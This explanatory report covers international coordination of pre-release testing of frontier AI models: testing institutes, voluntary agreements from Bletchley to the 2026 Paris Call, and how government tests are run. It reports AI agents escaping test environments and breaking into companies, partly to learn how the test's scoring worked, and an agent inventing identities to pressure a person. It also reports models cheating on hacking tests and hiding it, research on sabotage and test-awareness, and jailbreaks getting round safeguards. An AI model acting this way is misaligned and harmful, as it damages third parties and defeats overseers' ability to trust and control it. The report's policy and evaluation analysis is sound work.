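# International coordination on testing frontier AI models before release

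## What is pre-release testing, and why do countries want to coordinate it?

Pre-release testing means evaluating an AI model before customers or the public can use it. Developers test their own models, and since 2023 several governments have set up institutes to test them too. Those governments and some of the companies have also made agreements meant to make testing consistent across countries. Most of the agreements are voluntary, and the bodies that carry them out are only a few years old.

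Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available when they are built. The threshold rises as models improve, and governments have not agreed on where to set it, so two governments can both promise to test frontier models but mean different models. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, has pointed to a lack of consensus on how a "frontier" model differs from an "advanced" or a "general purpose" one. There is also no consensus on what counts as red-teaming, in which a team attacks a system to find its weaknesses.

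An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Tests for dangerous capabilities are easy to confuse with tests of safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run a well-known example of each, both described in an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis. In 2026, the US company Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous to release but gave AISI access to it. Within a week, AISI warned in a published evaluation that the model could hack into critical infrastructure that had previously been secure. This was a capability test, because AISI wanted to know what the model could do in the hands of someone who meant harm. AISI ran the safeguard test in 2025, on OpenAI's GPT-5. It found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have let users get help with biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them before releasing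 the model.

A very capable model may still be fit to release if its safeguards are strong enough, so testers usually want to assess both its capability and its safeguards. They test safeguards by leaving them on and trying to get round them, but often switch them off to measure capability. In its own hacking tests, AISI disabled the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that catch hacking requests, to "best assess the maximum capability of models", according to a statement quoted in ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026).

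Switching off the filters is one part of elicitation, which is testers' effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools and computing time. Reassuring results call for caution because stronger elicitation might reveal abilities that the testers missed. If a model fails all ten tries at a task, the team has learned only that it fails in ten tries with those tools and prompts. Another team with a larger computing budget might see it succeed.

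A testing institute is a government body that evaluates advanced AI. The UK and the US announced theirs around the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea and others followed. Their powers differ. AISI cannot impose a decision on a company or on another government, whereas the European Union's AI Office enforces the AI Act and may fine the providers of general-purpose models.

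### What "harmonised" can mean

Officials who want harmonised testing may be asking for any of three things. The first is shared methods, where institutes in different countries run the same tests in the same way but don't necessarily share the findings. The second is shared results, where an institute tells its counterparts what it found. The third, mutual recognition, goes furthest, because a government accepts another country's test instead of running its own.

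Much of the joint work so far has gone into shared methods. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, or the Network), first met in November 2024. Before the meeting, its US, UK and Singaporean members led a pilot test of a single model. The Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* calls the test a "proof-of-concept". The organisers ran the model on two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, and documented their procedures so that members could discuss how differences in method affected the results. According to the AI Security Institute, the Network has since turned to guidance on subjects including the settings under which a model produces its answers, the criteria for scoring them, and ways to improve elicitation.

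Agreements to share test results have come with conditions. When the UK and US institutes agreed in April 2024 to exchange information on models' capabilities and risks, TIME reported that they would share it "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". A developer that lends an unreleased model to one institute can use the contract to limit disclosure. The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 also limits what is shared. Its signatories, listed in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), agreed to publish only their non-sensitive findings, using a standard format.

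None of them promised to accept another country's test in place of its own. This fits the scheme in *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), which ranks joint activities between AISI and the EU AI Office by how closely the two institutions must work together. Passing on test tools or interpretations requires only communication, while recognising each other's results falls under the closest form of collaboration. Two countries could adopt identical testing rules and still each insist on running the tests. Partnership on AI (2024), a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups, drew a related distinction between having similar rules and having institutions aligned well enough to recognise each other's functions.

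### Reasons to coordinate

The governments and companies behind the Paris Call noted that frontier models "transcend national borders in their development, deployment and impact", and that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks alone. A developer can offer a model over the internet to users in many countries at once, so any weakness its testers missed reaches all of them. Thurnherr and colleagues also worried about regulatory arbitrage, where developers take advantage of whichever country has the lightest rules.

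Skilled testers are scarce as well. AISI recruited from Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories, which CEPA says also helped it win the companies' trust. Few governments have managed the same. When Thurnherr and colleagues compared the two European bodies in March 2025, AISI had evaluated 16 models, while the EU AI Office had evaluated none and was still trying to hire a lead scientific adviser. AISI has since evaluated more than 30. A government starting now would have to hire from the same small pool, which would cost much more than borrowing methods and findings.

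Even a well-staffed institute has gaps that others can fill, such as language. Singapore, Japan and the UK led a joint exercise to improve testing in different languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes the exercise, which was presented in Paris in February 2025. Australia took part, and its Department of Industry, Science and Resources explained in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) that safety checks have to work in all the countries and languages where people use these models.

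Developers also have an interest in coordination, because each institute that wants to test a model before release takes up staff time and may delay the release. CEPA's article warned of overlapping evaluation regimes with confusing standards. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said in April 2024 that many companies were waiting for the UK and US institutes to settle common rules and procedures. Companies that had not yet handed over their models had an obvious motive to give this explanation, but repeated testing is a real burden that grows with the number of institutes.

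For most governments, the strongest motive is probably access to information about unreleased models. They have no frontier developer in their territory and little leverage over foreign ones. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos to only one body outside the US, AISI, for a safety assessment, so every other government had to rely on what Anthropic, the Americans or the British chose to tell it. CEPA's article said governments were unwilling to depend on the companies' own claims or on classified US assessments. Shared testing methods do little for governments that have no unreleased models to test and instead need other testers' results, along with some reason to trust them.

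### Reasons to hold back

An institute that tests an unreleased model learns things that the developer's competitors would like to know. Thurnherr and colleagues therefore recommended that AISI and the EU AI Office work separately on evaluations that need sensitive information or sensitive access to a model. They also noted that AISI handles proprietary information from companies, while the AI Office is a regulator. A company that voluntarily opens its model to AISI has good reason to ask whether the findings will reach a body that can fine it.

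National security further limits who can share test results. A detailed account of how a model helped someone towards a biological weapon, or which software it broke into, is useful to an attacker. Part of the US government's testing has been classified since June 2026. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, told CEPA that the British partnership with Washington was "very robust". CEPA's article attributed this to the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing group of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Most members of the Network are outside that group.

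Rivalry is another obstacle. When the US government renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, the Commerce Department said the centre would represent American interests abroad and guard against burdensome foreign regulation of US technology. Neither the US nor China signed the Paris Call. Bradley could imagine Western testers warning China about a catastrophic risk, such as a model that could help build a biological weapon. Such a warning would require far less cooperation than testing models together.

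Thurnherr and colleagues gave another argument for separation that applies even between close allies with no secrets from each other. They suggested that where methods are still uncertain, it can be worth having two institutions interpret the same evaluation independently. If one institute tests on behalf of ten countries and gets the answer wrong, the other nine may never find out. This weighs against mutual recognition for now, but not against sharing results, since people can only notice that two tests disagree if they see both.

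### Why demand rose in 2026

Interest in pre-release testing was already growing in the first half of 2026. In June, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to share their models with the federal government for evaluation before wider release, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026). Over the summer, news emerged that models being tested had broken into real systems.

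In mid-July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. On 21 July OpenAI said that the attackers were two of its own models, one of them unreleased. The models had escaped a closed environment during a capability test and gone to Hugging Face for material that would help them complete the test. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, added a fourth case, from January, which the company's first search had missed.

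On 4 August AISI reported an incident in its own hacking tests, in which agents had taken harmful action against real people and organisations. One agent had invented online identities to press a person into approving malicious code. Two days later Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. In September Google confirmed that Gemini models had entered three companies' servers in May (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

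The security firm Irregular was running the tests in which the Meta and Google models escaped, and it traced the Meta case to the same test-environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed. When several developers rely on one contractor, a single set-up mistake can affect all of them, which is a fair argument for common rules on how to contain a test. In AISI's case, the institute had deliberately given the models internet access and misjudged the risk. AISI is one of the most experienced government testers in the world, so moving tests from companies to public institutes would not remove the problem. All of these tests were run with safeguards reduced or switched off, so they are weak evidence about how the models behave for ordinary users.

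National leaders cited the incidents almost immediately. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), dated 21 September, opens with AI systems "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems" and demands mandatory testing before deployment. It also asks that countries in all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. Leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission had signed that version. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, put the number of countries at 21. The Paris Call followed seven weeks later, backed by nine governments and nine companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the French group CeSIA criticized it as too weak.

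### Main steps, November 2023 to November 2026

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley summit: 28 countries and the EU sign a declaration on AI risks; the UK and US announce testing institutes |
| April 2024 | The UK and US institutes agree to share information and plan a joint test |
| May 2024 | Seoul summit: companies make the Seoul commitments; governments agree to link their institutes |
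| November 2024 | The Network holds its first meeting, in San Francisco, after a pilot joint test |
| February 2025 | Paris summit: the Network presents its exercise on languages; the US and UK decline to sign the summit statement |
| June 2025 | The US institute becomes CAISI |
| July 2025 | The Network runs a joint testing exercise on AI agents |
| December 2025 | The Network takes its present name, with the UK as coordinator |
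| February 2026 | India hosts the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi |
| June 2026 | A US executive order asks companies to share models with the government before wider release |
| July–September 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI, Meta and Google disclose or confirm test incidents that reached real systems |
| 21 September 2026 | Leaders publish the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models |
| October 2026 | The US government renames CAISI again |
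| 9 November 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies sign the Paris Call |

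## What have governments and companies agreed about testing before release?

Since November 2023, governments and AI companies have produced five main texts relevant to testing frontier models before release, all of them voluntary. Only the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, from September 2026, describes pre-release testing as mandatory, and no company signed it. The companies' most demanding promise, made in Seoul in May 2024, was to hold back any model whose risks they could not reduce to a tolerable level. The Paris Call, which governments and companies signed together in November 2026, contains nothing as strict.

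| Text | Who joined | Notable absences | Testing before release | Who tests | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley testing statement, November 2023 | A small group of governments and leading companies | China | Yes, in general terms | Governments and companies | Nothing stated |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | DeepSeek; most Chinese developers | Companies assess risks before deployment | The company, with outside evaluators "as appropriate" | Left to each company |
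| Call for Control, September 2026 | 26 countries and the European Commission president by 25 September | US, China, UK; all companies | "Mandatory" | Companies and independent evaluators | Nothing stated |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies by 10 November | US, China, Google, Meta | Not required | Independent evaluators, "where appropriate" | Nothing stated |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic took part | Accounts differ on whether anyone signed | None in the published summary | Not specified | No enforcement |

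### Bletchley and Seoul

In a small session at the Bletchley summit on 2 November 2023, governments and companies agreed that both had a part in testing the next generation of models, before and after deployment, for risks to national security, safety and society. China did not take part in that session. The summit also produced the better-known Bletchley Declaration, which was not about testing and which both the US and China signed. Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) reports that the Declaration's signatories accepted that they had to cooperate to understand and manage the risks of advanced models.

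The UK issued the result as a chair's statement, which the host writes to sum up a discussion and participants do not sign. It set no deadline for testing to begin and did not settle how much access companies had to give governments. It served mainly as a reference point for later texts. Six months later, leaders of ten countries and the EU acknowledged it in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which affirmed the importance of cooperating on AI safety science.

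Sixteen companies made the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and four more joined later. The twenty include Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, along with Zhipu from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised to assess the risks of its frontier models before deploying them, and to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. The framework would set thresholds beyond which the company would treat a risk as intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

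That last promise would stop a release, unlike anything in the Paris Call. But each company set its own thresholds and decided whether a model had crossed them. Companies committed to consider the results of outside evaluations only "as appropriate", a phrase that reappeared in Paris.

METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies with published frameworks in March 2025, a month after the deadline. All twelve were Seoul signatories, which left eight of the twenty signatories off the list. One of the twelve, xAI, had published only a draft. It had said it would finish the framework within three months, but The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out in May that xAI had missed its own deadline. xAI published the final version in August 2025.

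The number of frameworks gives little idea of whether companies follow them. The best-known accusation of a breach concerned Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google made the model available in March 2025 and published its model card, the document in which a developer reports safety tests, some weeks later. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them. The commitments call for public transparency but set no date for publishing test results, so each side could cite the wording in its support. The Seoul summit also gave nobody the job of ruling on such disputes.

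### The Call for Control

The Call for Control came from governments alone. Norway and Finland led it and launched it on 21 September 2026 during the UN General Assembly. Some accounts give the date as 22 September because the Dutch government published it that day. France joined on 23 September. By 25 September, Perspektif counted 26 countries and European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen as supporters. Von der Leyen's support did not commit the EU's member states, and Italy and Poland were missing, as were the US, China and the UK. Japan and India had not signed by 22 September, according to Stanciuc.

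In the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland, the leaders ask companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and ask that qualified evaluators get "sufficient access" to assess the risks. This is the clearest demand for pre-release testing in any of the five texts, but it is less clear who would make the testing mandatory. Read literally, the sentence asks companies to write the requirement into their own protocols, which they could later change. If the leaders meant a legal duty, they would need legislation, and they did not promise to propose any. They also did not define "sufficient access".

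Governments called for common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents, and asked UN members to explore creating an international institution. Perspektif notes that none of this takes effect automatically.

Requiring tests before deployment would also have done little to prevent the best-known incident behind the Call, in which models that OpenAI was testing internally attacked Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, another US research nonprofit, published an investigation on 26 August. About 1,200 AI agents had joined a message channel they were not supposed to have, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked. The damage happened before release, during the kind of test that the Call would make compulsory. Preventing a repeat would require rules on how developers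 contain a model during testing and internal use, which the Call does not include.

### What the Paris Call commits its signatories to

President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the Paris meeting on 9 November 2026. The meeting produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which lists the Seoul commitments and the Call for Control among the efforts that laid its groundwork. But the Paris Call does not repeat the September demand, and it does not require developers to test models before releasing them.

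The signatories' closest commitment to pre-release testing is a joint promise to ensure "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised. The standards are to apply "across the model lifecycle", including before release, with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". The promise therefore commits signatories to pre-release testing only where such standards require it.

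The text is more cautious about what developers will do. According to the version on Government.nl, they will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The first condition lets a developer decide that a model is not risky enough to need an outside evaluator, although a main reason to bring one in would be to find out how risky the model is. The second lets a developer continue what it already does, so a company that gives outsiders a few days with a model, or no access at all, could say that it is keeping to its existing practice.

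In a post that Stanciuc reproduced, Macron said everyone had made commitments on evaluating the most advanced models' risks better, independently and in public. The text supports that as an aim, but its binding requirements for developers are much looser.

#### A common framework and published findings

The first of the Call's three commitments is to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The signatories want shared technical standards and test methods, especially for misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also mention models that act with growing autonomy or escape human control. They recognise that the Network can help make methods and results more comparable, but they don't put it in charge. The Call gives no deadline for the framework and doesn't say who will write it.

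The promise to publish is more concrete. The signatories agree to release the non-sensitive findings of "our evaluations" in a standardised format and to create a shared public repository. Because companies signed too, "our" should cover their tests as well as those of governments. On that reading, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to report results in the same format as AISI, which would be the largest practical change in the document. Outsiders could then see, for example, when two testers reached different conclusions about the same model.

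The Call leaves out details that will determine how useful the repository is. It says the contents "could encompass" red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress-test results, so an archive of methods with hardly any results would fit the description. The repository also has no host or budget. The Call doesn't say who decides which findings are sensitive, and if developers decide, they can withhold the results that matter most. Some of those results are dangerous to publish, so the exception for sensitive findings protects the public as well as the company's reputation.

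#### Responsibility

In the second commitment, on responsibility and accountability, developers "commit" to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to mechanisms for shutting down a model, including during training and internal use. The shutdown commitment goes further than the September call because it covers models that nobody outside the company has seen. It would apply to a case like the Hugging Face attack if the developer noticed in time.

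The shutdown promise covers only operations within the developer's control. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has published, can keep running it. For these models, the developers "acknowledge" the risk of abliteration, a technique that removes a model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, but they don't promise a particular remedy. They likewise "recognize" the importance of real-time monitoring, internal red-teaming and reporting lines that protect their own researchers.

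Governments recognise a need for liability law that makes clear who is accountable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. This is the closest they come to discussing the consequences of failure. Such law would matter only after a model had caused harm, so a developer that skipped an evaluation without causing harm would face no penalty under the Call.

#### Incident reporting

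The third commitment is to share information and build early warning systems. The signatories see value in classifying incidents the same way and in sharing "timely information" about serious incidents and warning signs that come before serious harm. Companies and governments could share this information among themselves or with each other. The signatories agreed to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help", but not to set up a new channel.

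No one has to report incidents within a fixed period, although Google took four months to confirm the break-ins by its models in May. A deadline would have achieved little in the January case that Anthropic's first search missed, because the company first needed better monitoring. Governments made one fairly firm promise on reporting, which was to offer confidential channels for employees and others to raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation.

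### Who signed the Paris Call

The published lists differ because the Call stayed open. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), posted on 9 November, names six countries and ten companies, and warns that the statement "is being updated". It also lists four supporters from civil society and research: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri. By 10 November, the list on Government.nl had grown to nine countries:

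- **On both lists:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway.
- **Added by 10 November:** Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

The Japanese developer Sakana AI no longer appeared, which left nine companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Domyn, Black Forest Labs and Synthesia. The Dutch page gives no reason for Sakana AI's absence. Only some of the nine build frontier models. Black Forest Labs is known for image generators and Synthesia for video avatars, while Hugging Face mainly hosts other people's models.

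The wording of the preamble also changed slightly. The Canadian version calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The French and Dutch versions add verification, which means checking that the parties do what they say, but none of the three commitments describes how to do this.

Stanciuc reported that Google, Meta, the US and China did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Google's absence leaves a large gap in any common reporting format because Google is one of the few companies whose models compete with OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

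Six of the nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) had already backed the Call for Control, which asked for mandatory testing. Seven weeks later, they signed a text that left it out. The most likely explanation is that companies had to agree to the second text but not the first. The softer wording may also have made it easier for the UK, which had not backed the September call, to sign. Germany, Spain, Australia, Singapore and South Africa supported the September call but were not on the Paris list of 10 November.

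### The Dumfries House Principles

A month after the Paris Call, companies helped launch a much more general set of principles. King Charles III had brought AI leaders together in September at Dumfries House, his estate in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions on international affairs, ran the confidential talks that followed. It published the ten principles at a Buckingham Palace reception on 4 December 2026.

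*Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (Ditchley Foundation, 2026) describes the principles as a framework of human values for judging choices about AI. They call for AI to serve people and the environment, for "prudence at the frontier", and for a fair sharing of benefits and burdens. Humans should remain responsible for the decisions with the greatest consequences, according to *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). Developers should also build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design", according to the principles as quoted in LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

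Ditchley's summary does not mention any test that a model must pass or any stage at which anyone must test it. In the same announcement, John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said it was up to engineers to turn the principles into practice, which included testing, verifying and monitoring systems as they change. The foundation says the aim is not to prescribe a system of regulation.

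Accounts conflict on whether the companies signed anything. LaCasse, citing the BBC, called Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories and said it was unclear whether the principles were binding. Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, described the principles as voluntary, with no list of signatories and no means of enforcement. Ditchley describes the companies as participants who contributed, which fits Faisal's account better. The principles are so broad that it would be hard to show a company had broken them. Google DeepMind, Nvidia and Amazon took part but are not on the Paris Call's list.

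### Are voluntary texts a step towards law?

The French AI safety group CeSIA (Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA) said the Paris Call was too weak, according to Stanciuc. The Call sets no shared limits on risk, which CeSIA had already been pressing for. In September 2025, CeSIA helped organise the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for.

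Without shared limits, comparable tests may lead to different decisions. Suppose two companies find that their models give a beginner the same amount of help in making a biological weapon. One company's framework treats that as intolerable, so it holds its model back. The other has set a higher threshold and releases its model. A standard reporting format would let everyone see the difference, but nobody could say that the second company had broken the Paris Call. The cautious company would also lose customers to its rival, which gives both companies a reason to set their thresholds high.

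The charge that the Call lacks force is hard to dispute, because it has no deadlines, no one to hear complaints and no penalties. The other agreements also lack force. Even the White House's separate accord with US developers, which sets deadlines, has no known penalty for missing them, according to LaCasse.

For now, voluntary texts have an advantage over a treaty because companies can sign them even when their governments do not. The US did not sign the Paris Call, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did. A treaty among the nine signatory governments would have no direct authority over how those companies test models in the US. The governments could set conditions for selling a model in their own markets, but most of those markets are too small for them to count on a developer accepting strict terms.

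There is also some precedent for voluntary promises becoming rules. The Seoul commitments made it normal for a frontier developer to publish a safety framework. In July 2025, the EU published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which providers of the most capable models write a similar framework to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. It is hard to know how much the Seoul commitments contributed to this, because the EU had settled the text of the AI Act before the companies met. But lawmakers can more easily require a document that a dozen companies have already shown they can produce. They can also learn from the voluntary versions which parts companies tend to leave vague.

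The Paris Call could work in the same way, because its signatories have promised to comply with whatever standards their national authorities set. If the UK or Japan made pre-release testing compulsory, companies that signed would find it awkward to object in principle. They could still dispute the details, and the qualified wording on outside evaluation would help them do so.

The opposite risk is that a voluntary text takes the place of a law. Ministers can point to a signed declaration as evidence that they have acted, and companies can argue that regulation should wait until the declaration has had time to work. The Seoul record gives reason to suspect this. Its signatories had nine months to publish a document whose contents they could choose, and two in five were not on METR's list a month after the deadline. The case for the voluntary route would be stronger if the Paris signatories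 set a date for opening the repository and said who would run it. Neither step needs a new law.

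## How does an outside body test a model before release?

The Paris Call lets developers support outside evaluation in line with their "existing practices". Much of that practice dates from late 2024, when the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI, the forerunner of CAISI) and the UK's AISI jointly tested two unreleased models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The institutes published long technical reports on both tests, so outsiders can follow most of the process.

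### From the access agreement to the release decision

Outside testers need the developer's consent, so the two first agree on who may use the model, for how long, and what the testers may reveal. To prevent leaks, METR (2026) sorts its confidential information into six levels. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by codename.

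The developer then supplies a version of the model. Training produces a series of saved copies, called checkpoints, and outsiders may get a different checkpoint from the one customers eventually use. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. For the o1 test, OpenAI supplied an early version without its full set of safeguards. That version also had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

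The institutes had a limited period with each model. In their report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) set out what their staff did with the time:

1. They ran trial tests on a set of practice tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults that made the model seem weaker than it was.
2. They adjusted the prompts and the software environment to fix those faults.
3. They ran the full set of tests.
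4. They reviewed the results and wrote up their findings.

With o1, faults remained after the full run, so staff went back to the practice tasks and then ran everything again.

In many of the tests, the model acted as an agent, working through a task in steps. At each step, the testing software sent the model a description of the task and the tools it could use, and a record of its actions so far. The model proposed a command, and the software ran it in an isolated environment and added the result to the next prompt. This continued until the model succeeded or reached the step limit.

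In the hacking tasks, the model had to find a "flag", usually a random string of characters hidden in a target system. A computer could score these tasks by checking whether the model had produced the right string. AISI used 47 of these tasks. Its staff and outside experts had written 32 of them privately so that the answers were less likely to appear in the model's training data. When the model failed, AISI staff sometimes gave it a hint or corrected one of its steps to find out how little help it needed.

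Both institutes gave the developers their initial findings before release but published their results afterwards. Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their results on 19 November. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the institutes published on 18 December. OpenAI's report on o1 mentioned the government tests but left out the results.

The institutes had no say over release. They wrote that nobody should read their findings as a sign that either model was "safe or appropriate for release". The developer makes that judgement. For example, Anthropic (2026) determined in its June 2026 report on Claude Sonnet 5 that the model fell below the company's threshold for automated AI research. An institute's findings can still change what a company does, as when OpenAI fixed the weaknesses that AISI had found in GPT-5.

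### What the 2024 tests found

Both tests covered hacking, biology, and software and AI development, and the test of the upgraded Sonnet also covered safeguards. The institutes compared each new model with models already on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because a new model that performs no better than these probably adds little risk. The o1 test also used the upgraded Sonnet for comparison.

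| Test | Institute | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking, "technical non-expert" level | UK | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking, "apprentice" level | UK | 36% | 29% | 46% or 36% | 46% |
| Improving a machine-learning model | US | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
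| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The hacking scores use Pass@10, which counts a task as solved if the model succeeds in at least one of ten attempts. This makes sense for hacking because an attacker can usually tell whether an attempt has worked, and try again if it hasn't. On the public challenges, o1 solved 45% on Pass@10 but only 35% on an average single attempt.

Many of the gaps in the table are too small to mean much. The apprentice level, for people with one to three years' professional experience, had 14 tasks in the Sonnet test, so scores of 36% and 29% mean that one model solved five tasks and the other solved four. The institutes calculated the standard error, a measure of uncertainty, by dividing the standard deviation of the task scores by the square root of the number of tasks. For five successes in 14 tasks, this is √(0.36 × 0.64 ÷ 14), or about 13 percentage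 points, which is larger than the seven-point gap between the models.

Official accounts conflict on o1's figure at apprentice level. The technical report gives 46%, while NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* gives 36%. Both are consistent with NIST's overall finding that o1 performed largely as well as the comparison models. The exception was cryptography, where o1 solved three challenges that no other model had completed.

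The scores on improving a machine-learning model are also puzzling. The upgraded Sonnet scored 57% in its own test, but the best comparison model in the o1 test scored 49% on the same benchmark. Either the US institute left Sonnet out of that comparison, or Sonnet's score fell by at least eight points between the two tests.

In biology, the US institute used multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work and compared the models with PhD-level experts. Sonnet did worse than the experts on three of the five question sets and about as well on reading tables. With a programming tool that included biology software, it did slightly better than the experts on DNA and protein sequences. Without the tool, it did much worse than they did, so a tester who hadn't supplied one would have underestimated the model. AISI kept its biology findings on both models private.

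The safeguard results were clearer. Publicly available jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, worked in most of the US institute's tests of Sonnet. AISI could also routinely get round the safeguards, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. NIST warned that developers may have other protections against misuse, so these results could not establish the model's overall risk.

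### How government tests have changed

By 2026, AISI could publish much faster. It issued its warning about Claude Mythos within a week, while Anthropic was still withholding the model from general release. This gave outsiders time to prepare, which the 2024 reports had not done.

As well as capability, AISI tests whether a model reliably pursues the goals it is supposed to. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) described its methods. They placed four models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, in simulated scenarios as research assistants at a frontier AI company and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. They also studied whether the models could tell a test from real use. The joint tests of 2024 had no comparable section.

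Scoring has become harder too. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had tested five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks. According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), all five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. A model that gets the flag through a shortcut hasn't shown that it can break into the target. Testers therefore need to check how the model found the flag, which takes longer than matching a string of characters.

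AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident it reported in August 2026, in which agents in its hacking tests acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, announced that most testing could resume after AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and reassessed the design of the tests and their environments. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. Stricter limits make the tests safer, but they may hide some of what a model could do in an attacker's hands.

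The public record of government testing is still incomplete. Part of the US work is classified. AISI's access also became less certain in September 2026, when Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that both companies might keep new models from AISI.

### What each level of access allows

The most basic access lets testers send queries to the model much as a customer would, with its safeguards on. If the model gives dangerous help, the testers have shown that a user could get it. A refusal is harder to interpret because the model may lack the knowledge or may be withholding it. Testers with this access can learn a lot about the safeguards but can't rule out a dangerous capability.

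Safeguards can make a model fail at a task it is able to do, so testers can judge its abilities better with the safeguards off. Google DeepMind has let outside groups turn its safety filters down or off, according to a forum post called *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. If a model still fails without safeguards, testers have better evidence that it lacks the ability, provided they have given it suitable tools and enough attempts.

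Some testers can also read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Souly and colleagues had full access to it for Anthropic's Claude models but not for GPT-5. Suppose two models complete a task honestly, but one first considers sabotaging it and decides that it would probably get caught. Only the chain of thought would reveal the difference. Without full access to GPT-5's, it is harder to compare its intentions with those of the Claude models.

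Even full access to a model's reasoning may become less useful. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2 December 2026) reported that several properties that make monitoring possible were weakening in AISI's pre-release tests.

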